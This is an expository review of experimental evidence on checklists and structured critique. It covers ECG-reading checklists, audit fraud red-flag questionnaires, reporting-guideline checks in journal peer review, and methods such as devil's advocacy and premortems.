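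In an experiment by researchers in Rotterdam, 42 first-year trainees in general practice read nine ECGs without a checklist: three normal, three with atrial fibrillation and three with ischaemia. A week later, they reread the same ECGs with either a debiasing or a content checklist, assigned at random. Accuracy on normal ECGs rose from 64 percent to 68 percent with the debiasing checklist and 73 percent with the content checklist. Overall accuracy rose from 55 percent to 61 and 63 percent, respectively, but the combined improvement was not statistically significant.

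There was no sign that the checklists caused false alarms. But nobody read the tracings twice without a checklist, so practice may have produced the improvement and could also have hidden some harm from the checklists. The trainees' confidence matched their accuracy more closely the second time, but that might also be due to practice. The trainees' excessive caution was a bigger problem than the checklists. They often chose the wrong next step for patients with normal tracings or atrial fibrillation, and more than 90 percent of those mistakes were unnecessary referrals to a cardiologist. The checklists didn't significantly change this.

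*Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists* (2026) tested a checklist with paediatricians who read children's heart tracings for signs linked to sudden cardiac death. The checklist did not significantly improve their detection of abnormalities or their decisions about which children to refer. The investigators suggest that a checklist may not be enough when the main problem is a lack of expertise, and that their deliberately short one may have taught the doctors too little. They also warn that a checklist can cause false alarms by restricting attention to the listed items. For example, a doctor might overlook that an unusual tracing is normal for a child's age.

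## Fraud red-flag questionnaires in financial auditing

Fraud is rare, and the people who commit it try to hide it. Few auditors see enough frauds to learn the patterns from experience, so many audit firms give them a questionnaire about red flags, or warning signs of fraud.

Wood's *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect* gives an example questionnaire with 19 yes-or-no questions drawn from a US auditing standard. Seven are about management, such as whether a single person or small group controls the company. Three are about the industry, such as whether competition is squeezing profits. The other nine cover the company's operations and finances, including heavy debt and unusually rapid growth.

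The senior auditor on the job usually completes the questionnaire and proposes a fraud risk rating, which a manager and a partner then review. The firm can keep the completed questionnaire as evidence that its staff considered fraud.

The rating should influence the audit plan, but an auditor can't tell from the rating alone what to test. The US standard SAS 99, issued in 2002, therefore requires auditors to work out how and where fraud might be occurring and to choose tests that address it. *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, a 2008 dissertation by Simon, describes a company that has sharply raised its customers' credit limits without setting aside more money for unpaid bills. If its managers want to continue a run of rising profits, they may be recording sales to customers who are unlikely to pay. An auditor who suspects this can check whether those customers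 have paid.

Even turning questionnaire answers into a rating is difficult. *Measurement and Combination of Red Flags*, which predates SAS 99, notes that the professional literature gave auditors no guidance on combining the flags.

### Lower ratings in fraud cases

Pincus (1989) tested a red-flag questionnaire on two cases, one with fraud and one without. According to Wood, auditors who used the questionnaire rated the risk lower in the fraud case than auditors who didn't. It made no significant difference in the case without fraud. The questionnaire seems to have made it harder to tell the two companies apart, rather than making auditors more trusting in general, which would have lowered both ratings.

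Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, gave 69 auditors a case based on a real fraud that led to enforcement action by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The auditors rated the risk and designed a programme of tests, which the researchers compared with a benchmark that a panel of experts had validated. The researchers varied whether auditors had a standard risk checklist and whether they had a standard audit programme to start from.

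Auditors with the checklist rated the risk lower than those without it. Auditors with the standard programme designed less effective tests for fraud and were no more willing to consult a fraud expert. The experiment is good evidence that standard tools can do harm, but it used only one case, so it can't show how the checklist would have affected ratings of an honest company or whether the checklist was an unusually poor match for this fraud.

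Higher risk ratings were not associated with better tests, but they were associated with a greater desire to consult a specialist. A checklist that lowers the rating could therefore cause harm by making auditors less likely to ask for help.

### Absent flags and irrelevant facts

Dilution, in which uninformative facts weaken the effect of informative ones, may explain the lower ratings. Even for a fraudulent company, most answers on a long questionnaire will be "no", which can reassure the auditor. Pincus similarly suggested that auditors without the questionnaire might have concentrated on the bad signs, while those with it considered a more balanced mixture of good, neutral and bad ones.

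An invented example shows how little some of those noes should count. Suppose that 1 percent of companies commit fraud, and that each of 19 flags appears in 10 percent of fraudulent companies and 2 percent of honest ones. If the flags are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of fraud by 5 for each yes (0.10/0.02) and by about 0.92 for each no (0.90/0.98). A company with three yeses and 16 noes then has these odds:

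1/99 × 5³ × 0.918¹⁶ ≈ 0.32

The probability of fraud is then 24 percent, or 24 times the average, although an auditor who counts the answers sees only three flags out of 19. Together, the 16 noes lower the probability from 56 percent to 24 percent, but a single yes still carries more weight than all of them combined.

Wood tested a related form of dilution with 140 senior auditors from four large firms. They rated the fraud risk at a textbook publisher, with or without the 19-question list. In the high-risk version, managers' pay depended on aggressive sales goals and the chief executive's family held four of the seven board seats. In the low-risk version, managers received fixed salaries and outsiders held six of the seven seats. Half of the descriptions also contained irrelevant facts, such as the company's decision to drop one of its 11 holidays. The table gives the average ratings on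 a scale from 0 to 9.

| | With questionnaire | Without questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, relevant facts only | 5.58 | 5.61 |
| Low risk, irrelevant facts added | 4.82 | 5.37 |
| High risk, relevant facts only | 7.00 | 6.07 |
| High risk, irrelevant facts added | 6.50 | 6.60 |

The irrelevant facts lowered ratings by an average of 0.63 points among auditors with the questionnaire and raised them by 0.15 among the others. Wood concludes that the questionnaire worsens dilution. She suggests that auditors treat the list as a description of a typical fraudulent company, so any fact that doesn't match it seems to be evidence against fraud.

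In the same table, auditors who used a questionnaire distinguished the two companies better. They rated the high-risk company 1.55 points above the low-risk one on average, compared with 0.85 points for the other auditors. The evidence for both dilution and this better separation is weak. Wood's P value for dilution was 0.04, but she counted only differences in the direction she had predicted, and the usual two-sided value is about 0.08. For the better separation, her figures give about 0.11. The experiment therefore doesn't confirm Pincus's finding that a questionnaire makes auditors underrate a risky company. One reason may be that Wood's list had items about aggressive goals and control by a small group, which were the main differences between the two versions.

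Dilution also happens without a questionnaire. Jean-Lin Seow (2009), in *Cue usage in financial statement fraud risk assessments*, had 107 people, nearly all of them company directors in Singapore, rate a company's fraud risk from 0 to 10. She then gave them four more facts that a panel of auditors and academics considered irrelevant, such as the company's donations to charity. The average rating fell from 5.5 to 3.6, and a short red-flag list had no significant effect on the size of the fall. Some participants may have had good reason to lower their ratings, because one of the four facts was that a new audit partner had taken over, which could plausibly discourage fraud.

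Seow ran the same experiment with 119 accounting students. The list helped students who knew less about accounting find more of the real warning signs, but it didn't help the more knowledgeable students. It also didn't significantly increase the number of real signs that directors found. Knowledgeable directors may have counted more irrelevant facts as warning signs when they had the list, but the statistical evidence is too weak to establish this. Seow suggests that the list prompted them to add their own mistaken theories about fraud.

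### Stopping too soon

A questionnaire could also lead auditors to stop searching too early, because they may feel finished once they have answered every question. In *Identifying Auditor Stopping Rules in Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, White and Harding asked 20 experienced auditors in Sydney to think aloud while they looked for the main audit risks in a 124-page file on a wine producer. The auditors sometimes seemed to work through a mental list of things to find, and at other times built up a picture of the company and looked for facts that didn't fit.

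Auditors who relied more on mental lists examined fewer documents (a correlation of −0.50). This fits the theory but doesn't show the effect of a printed checklist. White and Harding gave some auditors a printed checklist of 20 items, and most of them ignored it. Auditors who built up a picture of the company seemed to find more of the seven main risks, but the evidence is inconsistent. The correlation was positive, but when White and Harding split the group in half, the half that used this approach more found slightly fewer risks.

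A completed list may also reassure auditors about matters it doesn't cover. *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments* (van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker, 2013) tested this with 55 auditors at a large Dutch firm. Half of them first completed a checklist of the information that a company's accounts must contain. The accounts contained all of it, but this had no bearing on whether the company's aggressive accounting methods were appropriate. The auditors who had completed the checklist were more willing to accept those methods, especially if the company's management, rather than an independent audit committee, had hired them.

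Even an auditor who keeps searching may look only for what is on the list. Poh-Sun Seow (2011), in *The effects of decision aid structural restrictiveness on decision-making outcomes*, warns that users may neglect problems a decision aid doesn't mention, and that no aid can mention every one. Wood's questionnaire, for example, has an item on rapid growth but none on credit limits or unpaid bills, so an auditor could answer all 19 questions correctly without thinking of the scheme with the raised credit limits.

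### Boritz and Timoshenko's reply

Boritz and Timoshenko object that researchers often read these experiments as evidence against checklists in general. They point out that some of the criticism applies to generic lists used by individual auditors who must combine the answers in their heads. They recommend tailored questions and a formal model instead.

This fairly describes what Asare and Wright tested, and some evidence supports the remedy. Van Rinsum and colleagues report that in a 1997 experiment by Eining, Jones and Loebbecke, a checklist didn't help auditors judge the probability of fraud, but auditors who used a more advanced expert system were better at distinguishing fraudulent companies from honest ones. For internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent errors and fraud, the US audit regulator already recommends questionnaires tailored to each client, according to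 Murthy and Wheeler's *The Effects of Decision-Aid Design on Auditor Performance* (2017).

A formal model would stop auditors from giving 16 "no" answers too much weight. However, someone has to estimate how common each flag is among fraudulent companies, which is hard because auditors uncover so few of these companies. The model also can't account for fraud schemes that the questions leave out.

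Discussion might fill some of those gaps. Carpenter (2007) found that audit teams produced new, good-quality ideas about possible frauds when they brainstormed. Their risk ratings after the session were higher than the members' individual ratings before it, especially when fraud was present, so the ratings seem to have reflected more than general suspicion.

### A cue for experienced auditors

Hobson, Mayew and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Experienced Auditors' Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives*, tried a much shorter intervention. They recruited 31 auditors with an average of 24 years' experience. Each judged whether fraud was likely at four companies, using the financial statements and about seven minutes of the chief executive's answers to financial analysts. About half of the companies had later corrected their accounts and faced a fraud finding, an investigation or a class-action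 lawsuit.

Half the auditors also received a brief explanation of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they say something they know is untrue. The researchers told them it was a useful sign of deception but didn't explain how to recognise it in speech. After judging each company, these auditors rated how much dissonance the chief executive had felt.

| | Without the cue | With the cue |
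|---|---|---|
| Fraud companies judged correctly | 43% | 70% |
| Other companies judged correctly | 83% | 72% |

Only the improvement on fraud companies was statistically significant, but the decline on the others would still matter if it were real. Among 1,000 companies, 20 of them fraudulent, these rates would mean about five more frauds found and about 108 more false alarms, or about 20 false alarms for each extra fraud found. The trade-off would be better for the riskier companies Hobson and colleagues had in mind, such as doubtful prospective clients.

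The choice of companies also favoured the cue. For eight of the ten companies, the researchers deliberately chose pairs in which the fraud company's executives had scored much higher for vocal dissonance in an earlier study. The experiment shows that experienced auditors can use this cue when it is informative, but probably exaggerates how much it would help with ordinary companies.

Auditors with the cue were also better at identifying the sentences about the fraud, which could help them decide what to test. But across both conditions, auditors flagged only 27 percent of those sentences.

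*Experienced auditors better at fraud detection after a simple cue* (Ciciora, 2017) reports that audit students who received the same cue did no better than chance. In contrast, Jean-Lin Seow found that a list helped the students who knew least. Her list named specific warning signs, so it gave them some of the knowledge they lacked. The cue about dissonance only prompted people to use an ability they might not have.

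### From suspicion to a different audit

Simon's explanation for why higher risk ratings don't lead to better tests is that an auditor may distrust a company's managers and rate the risk as high without having any idea how they might be cheating. In his experiment, auditors who were prompted to link the red flags and unusual figures to management's goals identified more of the risks relevant to the actual fraud than auditors who weren't prompted, but not more risks in total.

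In Simon's study, auditors who identified more relevant risks also chose more tests that targeted the fraud, and those who identified more irrelevant risks chose more irrelevant tests. This is a correlation, not the result of random assignment, so part of it may reflect that good auditors are better at both identifying risks and choosing tests. It still suggests that a specific suspicion is more useful than a high score.

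Splitting the fraud risk judgment into parts has produced mixed results. Favere-Marchesi (2013) found that audit managers who broke the risk into components saw a greater need to change the audit plan and do more testing than managers who only sorted the red flags into categories. But when Simon, Smith and Zimbelman (2018) had auditors rate the likelihood and size of each risk separately, as auditing standards recommend, the auditors became less concerned about high-risk fraud schemes.

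Auditors also have reasons not to act on a suspicion. Extra tests cost money and can strain relations with the client. Hobson and colleagues cite evidence that auditors who expose a client's fraud lose that client about half the time, and that auditors who investigate fraud risks sceptically receive lower performance ratings. In an experiment by Brasel, Hatfield and colleagues (2019), asking a company's operational staff about fraud before testing its accounts made auditors more sceptical. But only those who were highly sceptical by nature became more inclined to act on their scepticism.

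Bauer, Hillison and colleagues (2021), in *Revising Audit Plans to Address Fraud Risk*, asked auditors to consider changing last year's audit plan for a company whose case file contained signs of fraud. Some had to decide on the plan, while others advised on it. Without a prompt, those deciding kept last year's plan. When prompted to revise it in an unconventional way, they did so regardless of how high they considered the risk, partly because they believed the regulator wanted such changes.

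With or without the prompt, the advisers' plans matched their own risk assessments more closely than the deciders' plans did, and were nearer to what experts recommended. The deciders therefore fell short at least partly because they did not use what they already knew. The researchers suggest that auditors seek informal advice or imagine that they are advising someone else. But advice helps only if the auditor in charge accepts it.

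## Reporting-guideline checklists in scientific peer review

A reviewer for a scientific journal can only ask for changes. The authors have to make them, and an editor has to insist if they don't. Peer review leaves a clearer record than most other uses of checklists, because journals keep the reviewers' reports and researchers can check whether each requested change appears in the published paper.

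### What the guidelines check

A reporting guideline lists the information a research paper must contain for readers to judge the study. The best known, CONSORT, covers randomised clinical trials and has 25 items and a flow diagram. More than 600 journals endorse it, according to *Impact of a short version of the CONSORT checklist for peer reviewers* (Speich, Schroter and colleagues, 2020).

Two CONSORT items cover how the investigators decided on the number of participants and how they kept the staff who enrolled patients from knowing which treatment the next patient would get. Staff who know this can steer healthier patients towards the treatment they favour. Of 1,122 trial reports from 2012, half didn't describe how the investigators had concealed the next treatment from these staff, and 31 percent didn't define the main outcome.

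Reviewers use a reporting guideline to check whether a paper includes certain information, not whether that information is true. A paper satisfies the item on blinding if it states that the doctors knew who got which treatment, or if it falsely states that they didn't. The admission still helps readers, who can trust the result less. But trials of these checklists measure only whether missing information gets added to papers, not whether reviewers notice false statements or bad methods.

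### Reminding reviewers

*Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) reports two randomised trials run with medical journals. The first involved seven journals and covered papers presenting the results of clinical trials. The second took place at one of those journals, covered protocols (detailed plans for clinical trials), and used a related guideline called SPIRIT.

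For half of the manuscripts, the journal sent each reviewer an extra email listing ten important items that authors often report poorly, with a short explanation of each. It told reviewers to check these items and request whatever was missing. The other reviewers received only the journal's usual instructions. Assessors who didn't know which group each manuscript was in then counted how many of the ten items each published paper reported adequately.

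| | With reminder | Without reminder | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial results (243 papers) | 69.3% | 66.6% | 2.7 (−2.6 to 8.0) |
| Trial protocols (178 papers) | 46.1% | 45.6% | 0.5 (−5.2 to 6.3) |

The investigators considered the reminder worthwhile if it added at least one item in ten. Both results were null, and their confidence intervals rule out a gain that large, but not a smaller one.

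An earlier trial at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish medical journal, had a similar result. In *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007) sent some reviewers a reporting guideline with a letter suggesting they use it. The papers they reviewed improved by 0.9 points more than the others on a quality scale from 36 to 180, a difference that was not statistically significant. Nobody asked the reviewers whether they had used the guideline, so the trial can't show whether they ignored it or used it without much effect.

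Speich and colleagues faced the same uncertainty. They suggested that busy, unpaid reviewers may have been unwilling to do more work, or may have known no more about reporting guidelines than the authors did. Or the reviewers may have asked for missing information that the authors did not supply.

### Following the requests

To find out where the reminder had failed, the same research group read the first-round reports that 1,459 reviewers had written on 533 of the manuscripts (Ramirez, Chiaborelli and colleagues, 2025, *Do peer reviewers comment on reporting items as instructed by the journal?*). Without knowing which manuscripts were in the reminder group, they recorded which of the ten items at least one reviewer had asked the authors to clarify. They then checked whether the published papers reported those items adequately.

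| Share of all items in the 533 manuscripts | With reminder | Without reminder | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queried by a reviewer | 21.1% | 13.1% | 8.0 |
| Queried, and the paper was published | 11.6% | 7.4% | 4.2 |
| Queried, and the published paper reported the item adequately | 6.5% | 3.9% | 2.6 |

The first row shows that the reminder changed what reviewers did. The 8.0-point gap has a confidence interval of 4.9 to 11.1, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Ramirez and colleagues conclude that the effect then faded because journals rejected many of the manuscripts and authors didn't make all the requested changes.

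Rejection explains less than the table suggests, because every row is a percentage of the items in all 533 manuscripts. When a journal rejects a manuscript, the reviewers' requests drop out of the count but the items stay in the total. In the 302 published papers alone, reviewers had queried 20.5 percent of items with the reminder and 13.0 percent without it. This 7.6-point gap is nearly as large as the original one, so rejected manuscripts can't explain why the published papers hardly improved.

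Some of the reminder's effect was lost because only about 55 percent of the queried items ended up adequately reported, 56 percent with the reminder and 53 percent without. Among published papers, this reduced the gap from 7.6 to 4.6 points. The reminder produced more requests, but authors were about as likely to satisfy each one with or without it.

The largest loss came earlier, when reviewers queried few of the items that needed work. With the reminder, they queried 21 percent of the items in the protocols, yet 54 percent of the items in the published protocols were still inadequate. If the submitted versions were no better, reviewers queried at most two in five of the inadequate items. However, the assessors counted an item with several parts as adequate only if the paper reported every part, and a reviewer might reasonably overlook a small omission.

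The reminder also led more reviewers to say that nothing was missing. With the reminder, 14 percent of manuscripts had at least one reviewer who wrote that all the items were adequately reported, compared with 4.5 percent without it. Nobody checked how many of these statements were right, but the average published paper in the two trials did not adequately report three to five of the ten items.

The remaining effect may not have disappeared entirely, as Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge. The 4.6 points probably overstate it, since authors may already have reported some of the queried items adequately or might have improved them anyway. But both confidence intervals for the published papers include 4.6 points, and the trials were too small to distinguish a gain of half an item per paper from no gain.

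Ramirez and colleagues recommend that journals make sure authors satisfy every request. These figures suggest, roughly, that doing so without any reminder would raise the share of adequately reported items by up to 6 percentage points, because reviewers had queried 13.0 percent of items in the published papers and authors had dealt with queries on only 6.9 percent of items. That is slightly more than the reminder could have achieved. Doing both could add up to 13.6 points, more than the one item in ten that the investigators wanted. These estimates assume that every query identified a real omission and that the authors had the missing information.

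### Asking authors for a completed checklist

Some journals ask authors to complete the checklist instead. In a 2014 survey of 168 biomedical journals, 106 mentioned CONSORT in their instructions and 38 of those required a completed checklist.

Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, tested a checklist requirement at the journal *PLOS ONE*, using the ARRIVE guidelines for reporting animal experiments. They randomised 1,689 manuscripts. For half of them, the journal told the authors to submit a checklist giving the page on which each item appeared. Trained assessors then checked the 672 manuscripts that the journal eventually accepted against the guidelines, which the researchers had divided into 38 parts.

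No paper in either group reported all the relevant parts. Full reporting was a very demanding target, so the results for the separate parts are more useful. The median paper reported 39.5 percent of the relevant parts with the checklist and 36.8 percent without it. The only part that improved significantly was the description of how the animals were kept, including their food and lighting, which appeared in 74 percent of papers with the checklist and 52 percent without it. Whether the person measuring the results knew which treatment each animal had received matters much more for judging a study, and about 19 percent of papers in both groups reported this.

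Of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group, 301 came with a completed checklist. The journal never compared these checklists with the manuscripts, so the requirement improved few papers. It also added a median of three days to their time in the editorial office.

Some items on the forms would have been difficult to check. The trial's assessors agreed closely on whether a title named the animal species, but no better than chance on whether a paper specified the unit of analysis (for example, individual animals or litters). A journal can hardly enforce an item if trained people can't agree on whether a paper satisfies it. Hair and colleagues suggest starting with fewer, important items. NC3Rs, the British organisation responsible for the guidelines, lists their trial among the evidence it used when it later revised them.

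Another option is to give authors the guideline while they are still writing, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, tested templates with the guideline items built in and found no reliable evidence that papers were more complete. An earlier trial of an online writing tool based on CONSORT found a moderate improvement.

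### A person who compares the form with the text

The most successful trial added a person whose only task was to check the reporting. Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, randomised 24 manuscripts at *BMJ Open*, a general medical journal that requires a completed CONSORT checklist. For 12 of the manuscripts, Blanco, a doctoral student who knew the guideline well, used the checklist submitted with each one to find where it addressed eight core items, then judged whether the text contained the required information.

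He wrote the authors a list of specific requests, which the editor sent with the ordinary reviews. For example, he asked authors to state who was blinded instead of just calling the trial "double-blind", and included a model sentence from another paper.

After revision, the manuscripts with this extra check adequately reported an average of 7.01 of the eight items, compared with 5.68 for the others. Adjusted for differences between the original versions, the gain was 1.43 items (confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58). These figures include estimated scores for six manuscripts that were never revised because the journal rejected them.

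The 18 manuscripts that authors did revise give a clearer picture:

| Average number of items adequately reported, out of 8 | Before review | After revision | Share of inadequate items put right |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the extra check | 5.01 | 7.45 | 82% |
| Usual review only | 5.46 | 5.90 | 17% |

The difference is very large, and the assessors didn't know which manuscripts had received the extra check. But the trial covered nine manuscripts in each group, at one journal, with one checker. It also can't show whether the checker's knowledge, the precise requests or the model sentences mattered most. It does suggest that authors can supply much of the missing information when told exactly what it is.

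Two trials at *Medicina Clínica* also support using a specialist, though less strongly. In the 2007 trial, where the letter to reviewers had little effect, adding a statistical reviewer improved papers by 5.5 points on the same scale (confidence interval 4.3 to 6.7). Statistical reviewers do much more than look for missing items, so the improvement didn't come only from better checking against a guideline.

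Cobo, Cortés and colleagues report a closer test in *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review* (2011). Some papers received an extra review from a senior statistician, who checked them against the relevant guideline and sent their authors an average of 13.5 suggestions. Overall quality improved in 43 percent of these papers and 20 percent of the others. But the main result, an average gain of 0.25 points on a five-point scale, was not statistically significant (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.54). Four papers in the comparison group also received the extra review by mistake. If they are counted with the papers that were supposed to get it, the gain rises to 0.33 points and is significant, but the comparison is no longer strictly randomised.

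Speich and colleagues cite this trial and the one at *BMJ Open* as showing a strong improvement from expert reviewers. That is fair for *BMJ Open*, but Cobo and colleagues say their effect was smaller than expected and "not definitively demonstrated". *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis, errs in the other direction by combining the 2011 trial with the 2007 letter to reviewers and finding no significant effect of a checklist. The average means little because suggesting that a reviewer use a guideline is very different from having a statistician work through it.

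The person who checks a manuscript against a reporting guideline may not need to be senior. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* found that trained junior researchers using an online tool based on CONSORT detected inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process. The study measured only detection, so it doesn't show whether authors would have acted on what the junior researchers found.

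The main obstacle is time. Blanco needed an average of 87 minutes per manuscript for just eight items, and the statistician in the 2011 trial took about 70 minutes to read each paper and write the review. Ramirez and colleagues suggest that paid specialists could do this work, perhaps with help from AI tools.

Even a thorough check may come too late to fix some problems. In the 2011 trial, authors followed the guideline-based suggestions less closely than those from ordinary reviewers. Cobo and colleagues think high standards are hard to meet once a study is over, and advise researchers to consult the guidelines before they begin. For example, authors who forgot to explain how they chose the sample size can add a sentence, but those who had no reason for their choice can only say so.

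## Devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and premortems

Groups use devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and premortems after drafting a plan but before carrying it out, whereas journals review finished studies. These methods give people a reason to criticise a plan they might otherwise let pass out of politeness or because everyone else seems to agree.

### How the methods work

Suppose a town council wants to replace two rural bus routes with minibuses that passengers book through an app. According to the draft plan, a similar scheme in another town cut costs by 30 percent.

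In devil's advocacy, the group writes down its plan and the assumptions behind it, and one member or a small subgroup attacks both. The group answers the objections or revises the plan, and can repeat this until no serious objections remain. The advocate doesn't have to believe the objections or suggest a better plan. Here, the advocate might object that many of the passengers are over 75 and don't own smartphones.

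In dialectical inquiry, one half of the group presents the plan and its assumptions. The other half reverses the main assumptions and builds a complete counter-plan based on them. If the council assumes that passengers will book in advance, the second half assumes that they won't, and might propose keeping both routes with smaller buses. The two halves debate until they agree on which assumptions to accept, then write a final plan based on those. A textbook from Macmillan defines the method as devil's advocacy extended from counterarguments to countersolutions.

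In a premortem, every team member criticizes the plan. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes the procedure. The leader briefs the team on the plan, then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally keep to themselves. For example, a council member might write that the operator couldn't find enough drivers. The team members then read out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until all the reasons have been listed. The manager later reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

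### Experiments with conflict in groups

In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan published an experiment that compared groups using devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or consensus to solve a strategy problem. The consensus groups discussed the problem freely and looked for a solution that every member could accept. Groups using either of the other two methods produced better recommendations and assumptions than the consensus groups, and dialectical inquiry led to better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to keep working together, which may help explain why organisations seldom choose to use the other two methods.

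"Quality" in these experiments is a judge's rating of what people wrote about a company in a case study. No company carried out the recommendations, so the ratings show which answers looked better, not which would have made more money. A group that has spent an hour defending its assumptions may also be rated higher because it explains them better.

Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, examined where the advantage comes from by comparing each group's work with the average of what its members produced individually. Groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry did significantly better than their average member, but consensus groups did not. Schweiger and Sandberg conclude that structured conflict makes better use of members' abilities. This is plausible, but the average member is a low standard,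 and a manager who could pick out the best individual answer might not need the group discussion.

Other experiments used a different comparison, the "expert approach", in which decision-makers rely on analyses and proposals from staff experts. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* gave people working on a company case either the expert approach, devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry, in writing or on videotape. Reading or watching a challenge is closer to the position of an approver working alone than debating in a meeting is.

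Charles Schwenk combined the experiments on both methods in a 1990 meta-analysis. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), it found that people who encountered a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who did not. Valacich and Schwenk write in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that groups perform better with either technique than with expert-based approaches that involve no conflict.

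These results support adding a critique to an expert's proposal, but the comparison favours the critique because people who receive both have more information than people who receive only the proposal. To show that the conflict itself helps, an experiment would have to give the proposal-only group the same facts in a neutral form.

It is also unclear which of the two methods is better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, had 25 groups work on a complex planning task. Groups using devil's advocacy developed better assumptions than those using dialectical inquiry, the opposite of the 1986 result, but took longer to produce a plan. With only about a dozen groups per method, either result could be due to chance. Devil's advocacy is more practical for most organisations because nobody has to write a second plan.

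### Assigned and sincere dissent

A devil's advocate may be less useful than a colleague who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment designed to test this. Each participant decided how much compensation to award in a case, and learned that two other people also favoured a low amount. Another person, B, either agreed or argued for a high amount. When B disagreed, participants learned either that this was B's true opinion or that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate.

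The researchers had written all the arguments in advance, so B's arguments were identical whether or not B supposedly believed them. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted these thoughts and separated participants' own ideas from paraphrases of what others had written.

An early comparison of devil's advocacy and authentic dissent suggested that a devil's advocate mainly leads people to think of more support for their original view, but it left unclear what the advocate really believed. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, therefore tested three versions of the advocate: one known to believe the assigned position, one known to reject it and one whose opinion was unknown. They also measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed, not only their thoughts.

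Sincere dissent did better than all three, even the advocate who believed the assigned position, so the assignment itself seems to weaken the effect. The explanation in *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, a Behavioral Scientist interview about sincere dissent, is that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. Listeners may also find it easier to dismiss an objection if they know that somebody had to raise one.

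Varol (2018), a popular writer, goes too far in concluding from this research that devil's advocacy doesn't work. Nemeth and colleagues compared an advocate with a sincere dissenter, whereas the experiments in Schwenk's meta-analysis compared an advocate with no challenge. An advocate can therefore be worse than a sincere dissenter but still better than no challenge.

Managers should look for someone who already disagrees with a plan before assigning a devil's advocate. De Dreu and Weingart cite an experiment by Schulz-Hardt, Mayer and Frey (2002) in which teams made better decisions when their members started with different preferences. But when everyone likes the plan, an assigned critic may be the only one available.

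### Does a premortem produce better reasons?

Klein supports the premortem with a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. In the study, people who imagined that an event had certainly occurred gave about 30 percent more reasons than people who considered that it might occur. The researchers didn't assess the quality of those reasons, but Klein writes that imagining an event has already happened increases people's ability to "correctly identify reasons" for future outcomes by 30 percent. Collins points out in *The premortem* that this misstates the finding.

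A premortem can lengthen a team's list of reasons why a plan might fail without finding more real flaws. Suppose a team normally lists 10 reasons, three of which are real flaws, and lists 13 with a premortem. If the extra reasons are as likely to be real flaws as the others, the team finds about four. If none of them is a real flaw, it still finds three and has a longer list to sort through.

In *Creativity in Strategic Planning*, a related experiment that did measure quality, Rollier and Turner (1992) gave 64 professional planners two simulated business tasks. One task used a scenario about the future, and the other used a scenario written as if the future events had already happened. The planners wrote more planning statements with the second type, and raters scored those plans higher on an 18-question scale, though some planners benefited more than others. This suggests that looking back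 from an imagined future can improve plans as well as lengthen them, but the scenarios described general business conditions, not the failure of the planner's own project.

An experiment reported by Gallop and Bischoff (2016) comes closest to measuring a detection rate. According to Collins, the researchers randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Each team used either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming, and had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new type of fuse to a torpedo. The plan came from a real project, so the researchers knew about serious problems that the original planners had missed.

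A panel of senior academics scored the risks for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams identified more risks that scored highly on both, and were better at finding the problems that had been missed in the real project. In *How to Catch a Black Swan*, a doctoral thesis on the same comparison, Gallop reports that the premortem was superior in three of the hypothesis tests.

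This is much better evidence than a count of reasons, because the answers were checked partly against what actually happened. But 101 people in teams of that size make only 17 to 25 teams, and they all worked on the same plan. The result also covers only problems that an engineer could foresee by thinking about the project, not how many false facts a team would notice in a document.

EFCOG, a group of US Energy Department contractors, recommends premortems because its members used them for almost eight years and listed up to 60 risks in half a day. The summary includes no mention of a comparison group or of how many of the 60 risks became problems. Brainstorming for half a day could also produce a long list.

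### Lower confidence

Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem in 2010 with 178 university students, who evaluated a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu epidemic. Collins reports that the premortem lowered students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as either listing pros and cons or listing only cons. After the students proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group, though it had also fallen most in that group.

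The researchers think the method works because it treats the failure as certain and concentrates on reasons for failure. Their results support the first explanation more than the second. Students who listed only cons also concentrated on reasons for failure, but they lost about as much confidence as students who listed both pros and cons.

Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident. If a group's confidence drops from 80 to 65 percent, its judgment becomes more accurate if plans of that kind succeed 60 percent of the time, but less accurate if they succeed 85 percent of the time. Nobody carried out the students' lockdown plan, so the experiment can't show whether their first or second opinion was closer to the truth.

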